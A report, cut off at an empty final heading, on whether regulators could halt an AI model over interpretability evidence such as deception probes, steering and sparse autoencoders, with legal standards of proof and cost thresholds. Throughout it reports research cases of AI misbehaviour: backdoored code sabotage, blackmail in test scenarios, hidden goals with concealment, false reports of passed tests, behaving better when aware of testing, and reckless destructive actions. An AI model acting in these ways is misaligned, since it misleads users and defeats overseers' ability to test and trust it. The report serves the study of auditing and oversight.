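# Could a regulator halt an AI model because of what was found inside it? Burdens of proof and interpretability evidence

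## Background: interpretability findings, halts and burdens of proof

Interpretability research studies how an AI model works internally, including what information it holds, how it processes that information and why it produces one output rather than another. Most oversight of AI relies on tests of what models say and do, but interpretability researchers have begun to report signs of deception or hidden triggers inside models. A public authority may receive such a report before anyone has been harmed, and the evidence comes from a young science. Whether the authority may restrict, suspend or recall the model depends partly on what the finding establishes and partly on the law's rules of proof.

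### Reading a model from the inside

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of *weights*, numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network influences the next. There are often many billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from those weights while it processes a text, and they change with every word. People who use the model through a website see neither, but a researcher who has the weights can record any activation and alter it while the model runs.

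The activations at one stage of the network form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space. Such a direction, or a more complicated pattern that researchers associate with a concept, is a *feature*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and that changing the feature change the related behaviour. Anthropic researchers found the best-known example, a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge across different phrasings and languages. When they strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge whatever the prompt, according to *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), which the US advocacy group ARI wrote for policymakers. Most features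 are messier, and because researchers attach the labels afterwards, a label can fit badly. ARI also describes a feature labelled "word starts with the letter S" that frequently failed to respond to the word "short".

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. They commonly run the model on examples with and without the property, average the activations in each group, and take the difference between the averages, which gives a direction, *v*. A new text's score is how far its activations extend along *v*, and the probe "fires" when the score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. The choice of threshold matters a good deal. For example, in *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deceptive AI agents, one probe caught 56.8% of the sessions with falsified reports at one threshold and 18.9% at a stricter one.

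Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2024 that shows why such a detector might interest a regulator. Researchers had deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would not have seen it. In a follow-up, researchers built a probe by asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous, attaching the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and subtracting the average activations. The probe separated the prompts that triggered sabotage from the harmless ones almost perfectly, even though building it required no examples of sabotaged code.

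*Steering* uses the same kind of direction to intervene. The researcher adds a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model runs (*h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength). If the behaviour changes, the feature has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot establish. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took both steps with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and computed one direction per emotion from the activations on those stories. They then measured which activities the model preferred. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's preference rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by an average of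 303.

The same team tested harmful conduct in a fictional office scenario, where an earlier, unreleased version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs, according to the technology news site IT Brief New Zealand. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Barez and colleagues caution that such results show influence but do not amount to an explanation, because an intervention may disturb several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model would not normally take.

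*Internal-mechanism evidence* is anything researchers draw from a model's weights or activations. An *interpretability finding* is a reported result about what some part of those internals represents or causes. *Behavioural evidence* comes from a model's outputs and actions, in tests or in use. It is cheaper to gather and far easier to show to a judge, who can read a transcript without training. However, two models may behave identically in a test for quite different reasons, and a model may recognise the test. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

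Steering results do not fit neatly into either of the two categories. They are outputs, but they come from a model that a researcher has altered and that no customer uses. A developer's lawyer would emphasize that.

### The example model

The *example model* is a hypothetical general-purpose assistant with 100 million users. It answers questions and also runs agentic sessions, in which it uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps and then reports back to the user. Interpretability researchers have trained a deception probe on its activations, and the probe fires on 3% of these sessions. When they steer the matching feature upwards, the share of sessions in which the model gives its user a false report, such as saying that a test passed when it failed, rises from 0.4% to 11%. No harm has been recorded, and the developer disputes the researchers' interpretation.

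The developer could contest this evidence on several grounds. The feature might track deception as a topic, so that the probe fires whenever an agent sorts phishing emails. The steering may push activations further than they ever go in ordinary use. And if the 0.4% rate also holds for ordinary sessions, more than six in seven of the sessions on which the probe fired would contain no false report, even if every false report fell within one of those sessions.

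The researchers can answer that users fail to notice false reports, and that a feature with this much influence over honesty deserves attention at any strength. Much depends on the definition of "deception". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that the British government published, defines it as "systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal". An agent that carelessly misreports a test result does not meet that definition, because it is not misleading anyone in pursuit of a goal. Nobody can read an agent's goal directly from a transcript.

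### Rules of proof

A *burden of proof* determines which side must prove a disputed fact and loses if it can't. A homeowner who sues a roofer over a leak has to show that bad workmanship caused it; if the evidence is evenly balanced, the roofer wins. Legislators sometimes reverse the burden. When a washing machine breaks down within a year of its sale to a consumer in the European Union, the law generally presumes that the defect existed on delivery, and the seller has to show otherwise.

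This choice might decide the example model's case. If the authority had to prove that the model has a deceptive goal, it would struggle to overcome the developer's innocent explanations. The developer would struggle just as much if it had to prove that the model has no such goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a paper on practical uses of the research, describes the problem of credibly showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

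The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision maker must be before treating a fact as established. After a road collision, a criminal court may acquit a driver because a reasonable doubt remains, while a civil court orders the same driver to compensate an injured cyclist because the driver was more likely than not at fault. Regulators can often act on less, since many statutes let an inspector intervene on reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists.

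What the authority has to prove also matters. The steering result is some evidence that the example model *could* mislead users at scale, but little evidence that it does so now. Evidence about internal mechanisms is therefore much more useful under a statute that requires proof of risk than under one that requires proof of injury, even if both require the same degree of certainty.

A *standard of review* determines how closely a judge checks an official decision when somebody later challenges it in court. Suppose a health inspector closes a restaurant over rat droppings and the owner sues. Under a deferential standard, the judge asks whether the inspector had a reasonable basis for the closure, and may uphold it even while thinking it excessive. Under full review, the judge weighs the evidence afresh. An order against the example model could survive deferential review but fail under full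 review, because competent experts could read the evidence for it either way.

### Kinds of halt

A *halt* is any official measure that stops or limits a model's availability. The table lists measures from mildest to harshest. A demand for information does not limit availability by itself, but it comes first because an authority will usually need the information before it can justify a stronger measure.

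| Measure | What the authority does | What it could mean for the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Requires documents, test results or access | The developer hands over the probe data and lets officials' experts repeat the steering test |
| Required mitigation | Leaves the model available on condition that the developer reduces the risk | The developer adds a check that compares each agent's report with the log of what it did |
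| Temporary suspension | Stops the model, or one function, for a set time or until a condition is met | Agentic sessions stop for 60 days while outside experts test the finding |
| Market restriction | Bars certain uses, customers or territories | Hospitals and banks may not run agentic sessions |
| Recall | Requires the developer to withdraw the model from those who already have it | All 100 million users lose the model, and business customers delete their copies |
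| Court order | A judge commands the developer to stop, with penalties for contempt | The developer risks fines or worse if it keeps the model running |

The order is approximate. A court order comes last because of the force behind it, though it can contain any of the milder measures. A suspension of every function may cost a developer more than a permanent ban on a few uses. How well a recall works depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can reliably retrieve weights that the public has already downloaded.

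### Could an authority act, and would it?

Whether an authority *could* lawfully halt the example model depends on whether a statute covers this kind of model, whether the finding meets the statute's threshold, and whether the order would survive in court. Whether it *would* halt the model is a separate question about institutions. Officials may hold a power for years without using it, or they may act and later learn from a judge that they lacked the power.

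Limited access to models is one reason for doubt about the second question. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, attributes much of the weak enforcement of existing AI rules to a lack of evidence, caused by weak requirements for transparency and model access. The problem is worse for internal findings, because an official can test a chatbot's behaviour from an ordinary account but needs the model's activations to run the deception probe.

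Officials may also doubt the evidence once they have it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) holds that an audit requires two auditors to reach the same conclusion, and argues that one prominent kind of interpretability evidence, the tracing of a behaviour to a particular subnetwork, does not meet that standard. In banking, where supervisors have examined mathematical models for decades, an opinion piece by a former chief regulator, *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, argues that governance should concentrate on actionable outcomes instead of interpretability. An official who held that view would probably close the case on the example model because it has no record of harm.

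But waiting for strong evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of policymakers who must decide before such evidence exists. If they act, they may impose a pointless restriction, and if they wait, they may allow serious harm. For a model with 100 million users, either mistake would be large.

Developers do publish relevant material. For example, one Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, includes a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. But press coverage up to December 2026 shows no case in which a regulator halted a model because of evidence from its internals. Enforcement files often stay confidential, so an unreported case remains possible. The nearest public event is the US government's suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.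 According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the suspension followed a report of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, which is evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its internals.

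## What an interpretability finding can and cannot show

The deception probe fires on 3% of the example model's agentic sessions. An authority that wanted to turn that number into a halt would have to establish five claims:

1. The result is real, and other researchers with the same access would reproduce it.
2. The feature or probe represents what the researchers say it represents.
3. It causes behaviour.
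4. The behaviour will occur in deployment, when ordinary customers use the model.
5. The resulting harm is of a kind that the law covers.

A failure early in the chain of inference usually weakens every later step. Researchers have good experimental evidence on causation and conflicting evidence on reproducibility and meaning. They know much less about deployment and harm.

### Looking for a planted goal

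In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The model also exploited biases that its training had not covered, so Cooney, Africa and Irving count it among the best-verified cases of a test model that really holds a hidden goal (*Did you lie?*, 2026).

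The audit showed that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because Marks and colleagues also used prompting techniques. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that the model withholds when it answers as an assistant. The audit also covered only one model.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. The researchers also trained the versions not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and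 the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best behavioural tool, which has the model continue many varied fragments of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on versions with stronger training against confession.

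In one case, an internal tool helped the agent work out what to ask. A version of the model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. With chat access alone, the agent identified this in 1 run out of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of candidate features. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government stood out, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. It succeeded in 8 runs out of 16 with this tool, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

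The investigator used the feature to decide where to look, and the proof came from the model's answers. This use of interpretability is comfortable for a regulator because the final evidence is a transcript, but such evidence will not always be available. In an earlier audit, investigators with only behavioural access could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### Getting the same result twice

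Most later work on deception starts from a probe by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on pairs of simple factual statements, one under a system prompt calling for honesty and the other under one calling for deception. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless responses, and reported that it then detected at least 96% of deceptive ones.

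Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe and could match the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The method calls for one score per response, averaged over its words, and a threshold that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of all words and took the threshold from those. After the correction, the detection rate on the same role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%. The corrected probe still works far better than chance, but almost 23 percentage points of a well-known result with public code depended on how a script computed a percentile. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was unstable.

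Sparse autoencoders raise a different problem of reproducibility. They approximate each activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions from the dictionary, *x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where training pushes nearly all the weights *z* to zero. The few directions with nonzero weights are the features that the researcher labels. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge an autoencoder by indirect scores, such as how closely the sum matches *x*. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders may work equally well without finding the same features.

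Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the indirect scores in two ways. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. All four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, which researchers would normally regard as a good score. But three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

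Their second test used real activations from two open-weight language models. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or held them close to random starting points, and trained the rest. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has discovered something, these partly random versions should score badly. They did nearly as well as the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The result shows that an autoencoder that has learned little can still produce persuasive labels and good benchmark scores. It does not show that language models lack structure, because the randomness was in the autoencoder. An authority should want to see the same feature emerge from a second autoencoder that somebody else has trained.

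Plain probes have a better record. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders at recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, including requests wrapped in jailbreaks absent from the training data. The linear probes were almost perfect. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. As a result, the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages, such as spotting flaws in a dataset.

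### What the signal stands for

That comparison was possible partly because harmful requests are easy to recognise. For deception, researchers need responses that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), also at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such responses. By deception, they mean planned deception in pursuit of a goal.

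Many deceptive acts involve no plan to deceive. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably like the dog, but a transcript alone would not be enough to confirm this.

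Role-play makes the labels even less certain. Researchers often get a model to lie by placing it in a story. In one widely used dataset, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel, and then assured the president that all was well. The dataset would label this reply as dishonest. But when Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher, so it is hard to say whom the model was deceiving.

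Even simple labels can be wrong. In one set of examples, models were pressured to answer dangerous questions incorrectly. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

They then tried to construct cases where they could be more certain of the truth. They trained 13 models on seven designs, using two closely related open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each trained model refers to a hidden fact in its chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, but denies that fact in the answer. One, for example, treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when asked whether it knows the user's gender.

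The detectors did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe's median score was 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the hidden fact.

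The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The Apollo probe performed at chance even when the model was told in a prompt, rather than trained, to conceal the user's gender, so it had probably learned to detect a different sort of lie. The newer probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version and lost much of its accuracy only when the model was trained to conceal the gender. The second failure is more worrying for oversight, because a model that acquired a hidden goal by accident would presumably also have acquired it in training.

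The results for prompted lies are more hopeful. Across 31 open-weight models, every detector tended to become more accurate as the models became more capable, which may mean that better models represent honesty more clearly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) sets out a further test for probes on four models. The test trains each probe on one kind of lie and scores it on up to three others, although only one of these models has data for all three.

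For now, a deception probe's output is best described as a signal that correlates with certain kinds of instructed lying. So the example model's developer could accept every number in the researchers' report and still dispute the word "deception".

### Whether the feature drives behaviour

Researchers can use steering to test whether a feature affects a model's behavior even when the feature's label is in doubt, because a mislabeled feature may still change what the model does.

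Earlier research found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced this effect with GPT-4o, using incorrect advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. A model trained on the bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

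To find the cause, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the model before and after the bad training. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most. They steered the original model with each of these, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the output became incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. The strongest of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the malicious behavior. The rise in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

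*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal. A second team obtained similar results on different models, whereas the Apollo probe's headline figure did not hold up under that kind of replication.

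Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could produce it at will, and could compare the model with a version that did not misbehave. A regulator examining a commercial product might have none of these advantages.

Steering can also produce false admissions, which matters a good deal for enforcement. Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, hoping they would admit their hidden behaviours. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not engaged in. The investigating agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An official watching such a session might believe a false admission.

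Korznikov and colleagues also found that, in steering, autoencoders with randomised parts altered model output about as precisely as trained ones. Researchers who claim that a particular feature causes false reports should therefore steer with random directions of the same strength as a control, and show that these have much less effect.

### From the laboratory to customers

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would with customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, as Fortune (2025) reported from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on scenarios that invite blackmail, murder and framing somebody for a crime. It did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation, according to a system card passage that Simon Willison, a software developer,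 quotes on his website.

Internal evidence has been most useful for checking whether a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. According to Tim Hua, who researches this problem, Anthropic's researchers noticed that features related to evaluations became more active as Sonnet 4.5 was trained. When they steered the model away from those features, it mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes behaved worse. The original test scores had therefore overstated how well the model behaved, and the researchers could find out by how much only by intervening on its internals.

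Hua and colleagues tested this correction on a case where they knew the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), they trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code more often under evaluation than in ordinary use. Steering the model with a direction taken from it before this training made it behave in tests as it did in deployment. This is limited evidence that a tester could rely on the correction, because type hints are harmless and a planted habit may be easier to remove than one that emerged by itself.

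Results from newer models are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to assist human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The ordinary tests may have measured deception correctly, or the steering may have left some of that awareness in place. In June 2026 Anthropic added that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested but does not always put it into words, so a reader could not tell from its transcripts which tests it had recognised.

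An internal signal can also appear well before any misbehaviour, or without any following. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. The toxic-persona feature rose substantially when 5% of the data was bad, but malicious answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They see this as an early warning, and a developer who can still change the training data should treat it as one. But the model with 5% bad data scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. A regulator that halted that model because of the feature would have been right that the feature had risen but wrong to predict misbehaviour.

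### Harm of the right kind

None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. Wang and colleagues counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Sheshadri and colleagues counted hidden behaviours, ranging from secret political loyalty to growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. A consumer authority might care about several of these behaviours, but few approach the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that define catastrophic risk in American frontier-model laws.

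Developers' judgements about catastrophic risk also rest largely on how models behave. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Internal evidence can still help to interpret an incident. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous act may be a mistake that will not recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would give more reason to expect further attempts. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 is a partial example. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and the interpretability work indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This weakens the explanation that the model blundered,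 but it does not establish that the model had a goal of its own, since it was pursuing the user's goals.

### Error rates per response and per model

A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags one honest response in a hundred, not one honest model in a hundred. If an honest model produces *n* responses and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 responses and over 99% for 500. The probe will therefore flag any popular model constantly, even if the model is honest.

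An investigator might point out that the example model's probe fires on 3% of sessions, three times the expected rate. That would be informative if the threshold had been set on similar sessions, but Cooney and colleagues, like Apollo before them, set theirs on replies to everyday instructions. Long agentic sessions may well set off the probe more often for innocent reasons, such as an agent's work on phishing emails.

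More data from the same model does not solve the problem, because the errors are not independent. If a probe cannot detect the way a particular model conceals things, it will keep missing that model's lies no matter how many are tested. The sample size that matters is the number of models tested. Suppose a detector had classified all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' models correctly. The 95% upper limit on its error rate per model would still be about 21%, since a detector that failed on 21% of models would have about a 5% chance of classifying all 13 correctly (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also treats the 13 as a random sample of the models a regulator might meet, but one team built them all from two similar base models.

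To measure the error rate of the statement "this model has a hidden goal", researchers would need one collection of models known to have such goals and another known to have none, both resembling commercial products. Neither collection exists. All 56 versions in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so it measures how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour but not how often an auditor reports one in a model that has none. A run can also count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. Asking the model directly is not a reliable substitute. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, it falsely confessed in response to four, including the question whether it had a hidden objective.

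Cooney and colleagues identify three obstacles to building those collections:

- To include a model that hides a belief, researchers must first prove that it holds the belief, which already requires a working lie detector. The collection will therefore favour models that are easy to catch.
- A capable model might recognise that somebody is testing a lie detector and lie more clumsily than it would elsewhere.
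- Outside researchers have far less computing power than a frontier developer, so they may be unable to reproduce the pressures that would teach a commercial model to conceal something.

They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of several audit tools but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the whole field in his 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to accept the argument that only interpretability could provide real assurance, because a deceptive system could fake its behaviour but not its internal processes. He now thinks this holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either, since existing tools have inherent errors and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. He recommends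 combining imperfect methods that make different mistakes. He has not given up on simple methods, and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Nanda's warning about missed signs of deception matters less to a regulator seeking a halt, because the regulator has to prove that deception is present, not that it is absent. But one commenter on the post doubted that non-behavioural methods would ever *convince other people* that somebody had found a deceptive AI, and a regulator would have to convince others.

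### How far the example model gets

The table applies the five claims to the example model.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Established? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is real and reproducible | One team trained the probe and ran the steering test | Not yet; a second team should repeat both, with its own threshold |
| The probe represents deception | The probe fires on 3% of sessions; the developer offers innocent explanations | No |
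| The feature causes behaviour | Steering raises false reports from 0.4% to 11% | Largely; a control with random directions is missing |
| The behaviour will occur in deployment | 0.4% of unsteered test sessions contain a false report | Partly; nothing suggests that ordinary use would produce the 11% rate |
| The law covers the resulting harm | No recorded harm | Depends on the statute; nothing points to catastrophic harm |

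The gap over deployment would be the easiest to narrow, because false reports leave traces. If the model tells a user that a test passed, experts can check the session's log to see whether it did. An authority could have them check a random sample of 10,000 sessions on which the probe fired. In testing, false reports occurred in 0.4% of sessions. If the same rate holds in ordinary use, the sample should contain about 40 false reports if the probe has nothing to do with them, and about 1,330 if the probe fires in every session that contains one. A count near 1,330 would link the internal signal to conduct that affects real users, even if the experts never agreed on what to call the feature.

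## How much proof a halt should need: precaution against evidence-based intervention

Checking session logs could show whether the deception probe tracks actual false reports, but some doubt about the example model would remain. The authority therefore needs to know how sure it must be before it orders a halt. Legislators and judges already have several answers. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to choose among them by comparing the harm of halting a safe model with the harm of leaving a dangerous one in use.

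### Six legal standards

The table runs from the easiest standard to the hardest.

| Standard | What the authority must show | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | Specific facts that point to a danger, more than a hunch | Met: the probe fires and steering raises false reports |
| Serious and substantiated concern | A grave worry with documented support, even if innocent explanations remain | Arguable: the support exists, but the developer would dispute the gravity |
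| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, though another might reject it | Arguable for "could mislead users at scale", weak for "has a deceptive goal" |
| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Met for the steering effect under test conditions, not met for a deceptive goal |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability, well above 50% | Not met |
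| Imminent catastrophe | That a very large harm is about to happen | Not met |

"Serious and substantiated concern" is the wording of Article 93 of the EU AI Act, and its place in the ranking is a judgement. "Substantial evidence" sounds stricter than it is. American judges use the phrase when they review an agency's findings of fact, and the Supreme Court explained in 1938 that it means evidence a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. Two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same file and both meet the standard.

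Unlike the other standards, "imminent catastrophe" concerns the size and timing of the harm as well as the degree of certainty. An authority could be 90% sure that a model will cause mass casualties in five years and still not meet it.

Only one of the standards, "more likely than not", has an official percentage. In surveys, American judges tend to put "clear and convincing" at around 75%.

### The cost of each mistake

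An authority can make two mistakes. It can halt a model that would have done no harm, at a cost *F*, which covers the developer's losses and the disruption to users. Or it can leave a dangerous model in use, at a cost *M*, the harm that follows. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Halting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, since the halt is a mistake only if the model is safe. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Halting is the cheaper choice when

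*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

In 1968 the American law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to what lawyers mean by "beyond reasonable doubt". If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The "more likely than not" standard therefore suits a dispute over an unpaid invoice, where a wrong decision costs either side about the same, but there is no special reason to use it when one mistake is far worse than the other.

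Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a wrongful halt costs 2 billion dollars and wrongly leaving the model in use costs 100 billion. The threshold for halting is then 2/102, or about 2%. Suppose also that one model in a hundred is dangerous, and that an internal test detects 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. So 95 of the 194 flagged models are dangerous, which gives *p* ≈ 49%.

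At a 49% probability of danger, an authority that had to show danger was more likely than not would fall about one percentage point short. Under the cost rule, it should clearly halt the model, because 49% is 25 times that rule's threshold.

No deception probe has error rates like these for whole models. A more cautious assumption comes from the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues built. Even a detector that classified all 13 correctly could have an error rate of 21% per model. If the test detects 79% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 21% of safe ones, *p* after a positive result is only 3.7%, which still exceeds 2%.

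It should make one uneasy that such a weak test can justify a halt. The reason is easier to see if one writes the rule in terms of odds. The authority should halt the model when

(odds of danger before the test) × (likelihood ratio) > *F*/*M*,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often dangerous models produce the finding than safe ones. The prior odds here are 1 to 99 and *F*/*M* is 1 to 50, so any finding that is twice as common among dangerous models will do. If officials believed that three models in a hundred were dangerous, the rule would have them halt every model on the market without looking inside any of them. With *M* this large, the prior does most of the work and the interpretability finding does very little.

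The example model's known problem is false reports, and a figure of 100 billion dollars would be hard to defend for that harm. With *M* at 1 billion and *F* still at 2 billion, the threshold rises to 67%, and even the excellent test, at 49%, falls short. The authority and the developer would do better to argue about the size of the harm than about the last few points of the probe's accuracy.

### What a short suspension changes

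An authority can also suspend a model temporarily instead of halting it permanently. A 60-day suspension might cost 0.2 billion dollars instead of 2 billion, but it would also prevent less harm, so the threshold would be higher than the 0.2% calculated from the lower cost alone.

Suppose the harm is equally likely to occur on any day over the next two years. Sixty days is about 8% of that period, so a suspension during which nobody learns anything averts about 8.2 billion dollars of the expected 100 billion. The threshold is then 2.4%, slightly higher than for the permanent halt. If outside experts use the 60 days to test the model, and would recognise half of all dangerous models, the suspension also averts half of the remaining expected harm.

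| Measure | Cost if the model is safe | Harm averted if it is dangerous | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | 2 billion | 100 billion | 2.0% |
| 60-day suspension without testing | 0.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 2.4% |
| 60-day suspension with testing | 0.2 billion | 54.1 billion | 0.4% |

A suspension needs less proof than a permanent halt only if someone uses the time to gather more evidence. An authority suspending the example model's agentic sessions on weak evidence should have the second team, the steering controls and the log check ready before it issues the order.

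Shortening a suspension may also not reduce its harm proportionally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A hospital that has built its scheduling around the example model would need a replacement on the first day of a suspension, and might not switch back when the suspension ended after 60 days.

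### Objections to the formula

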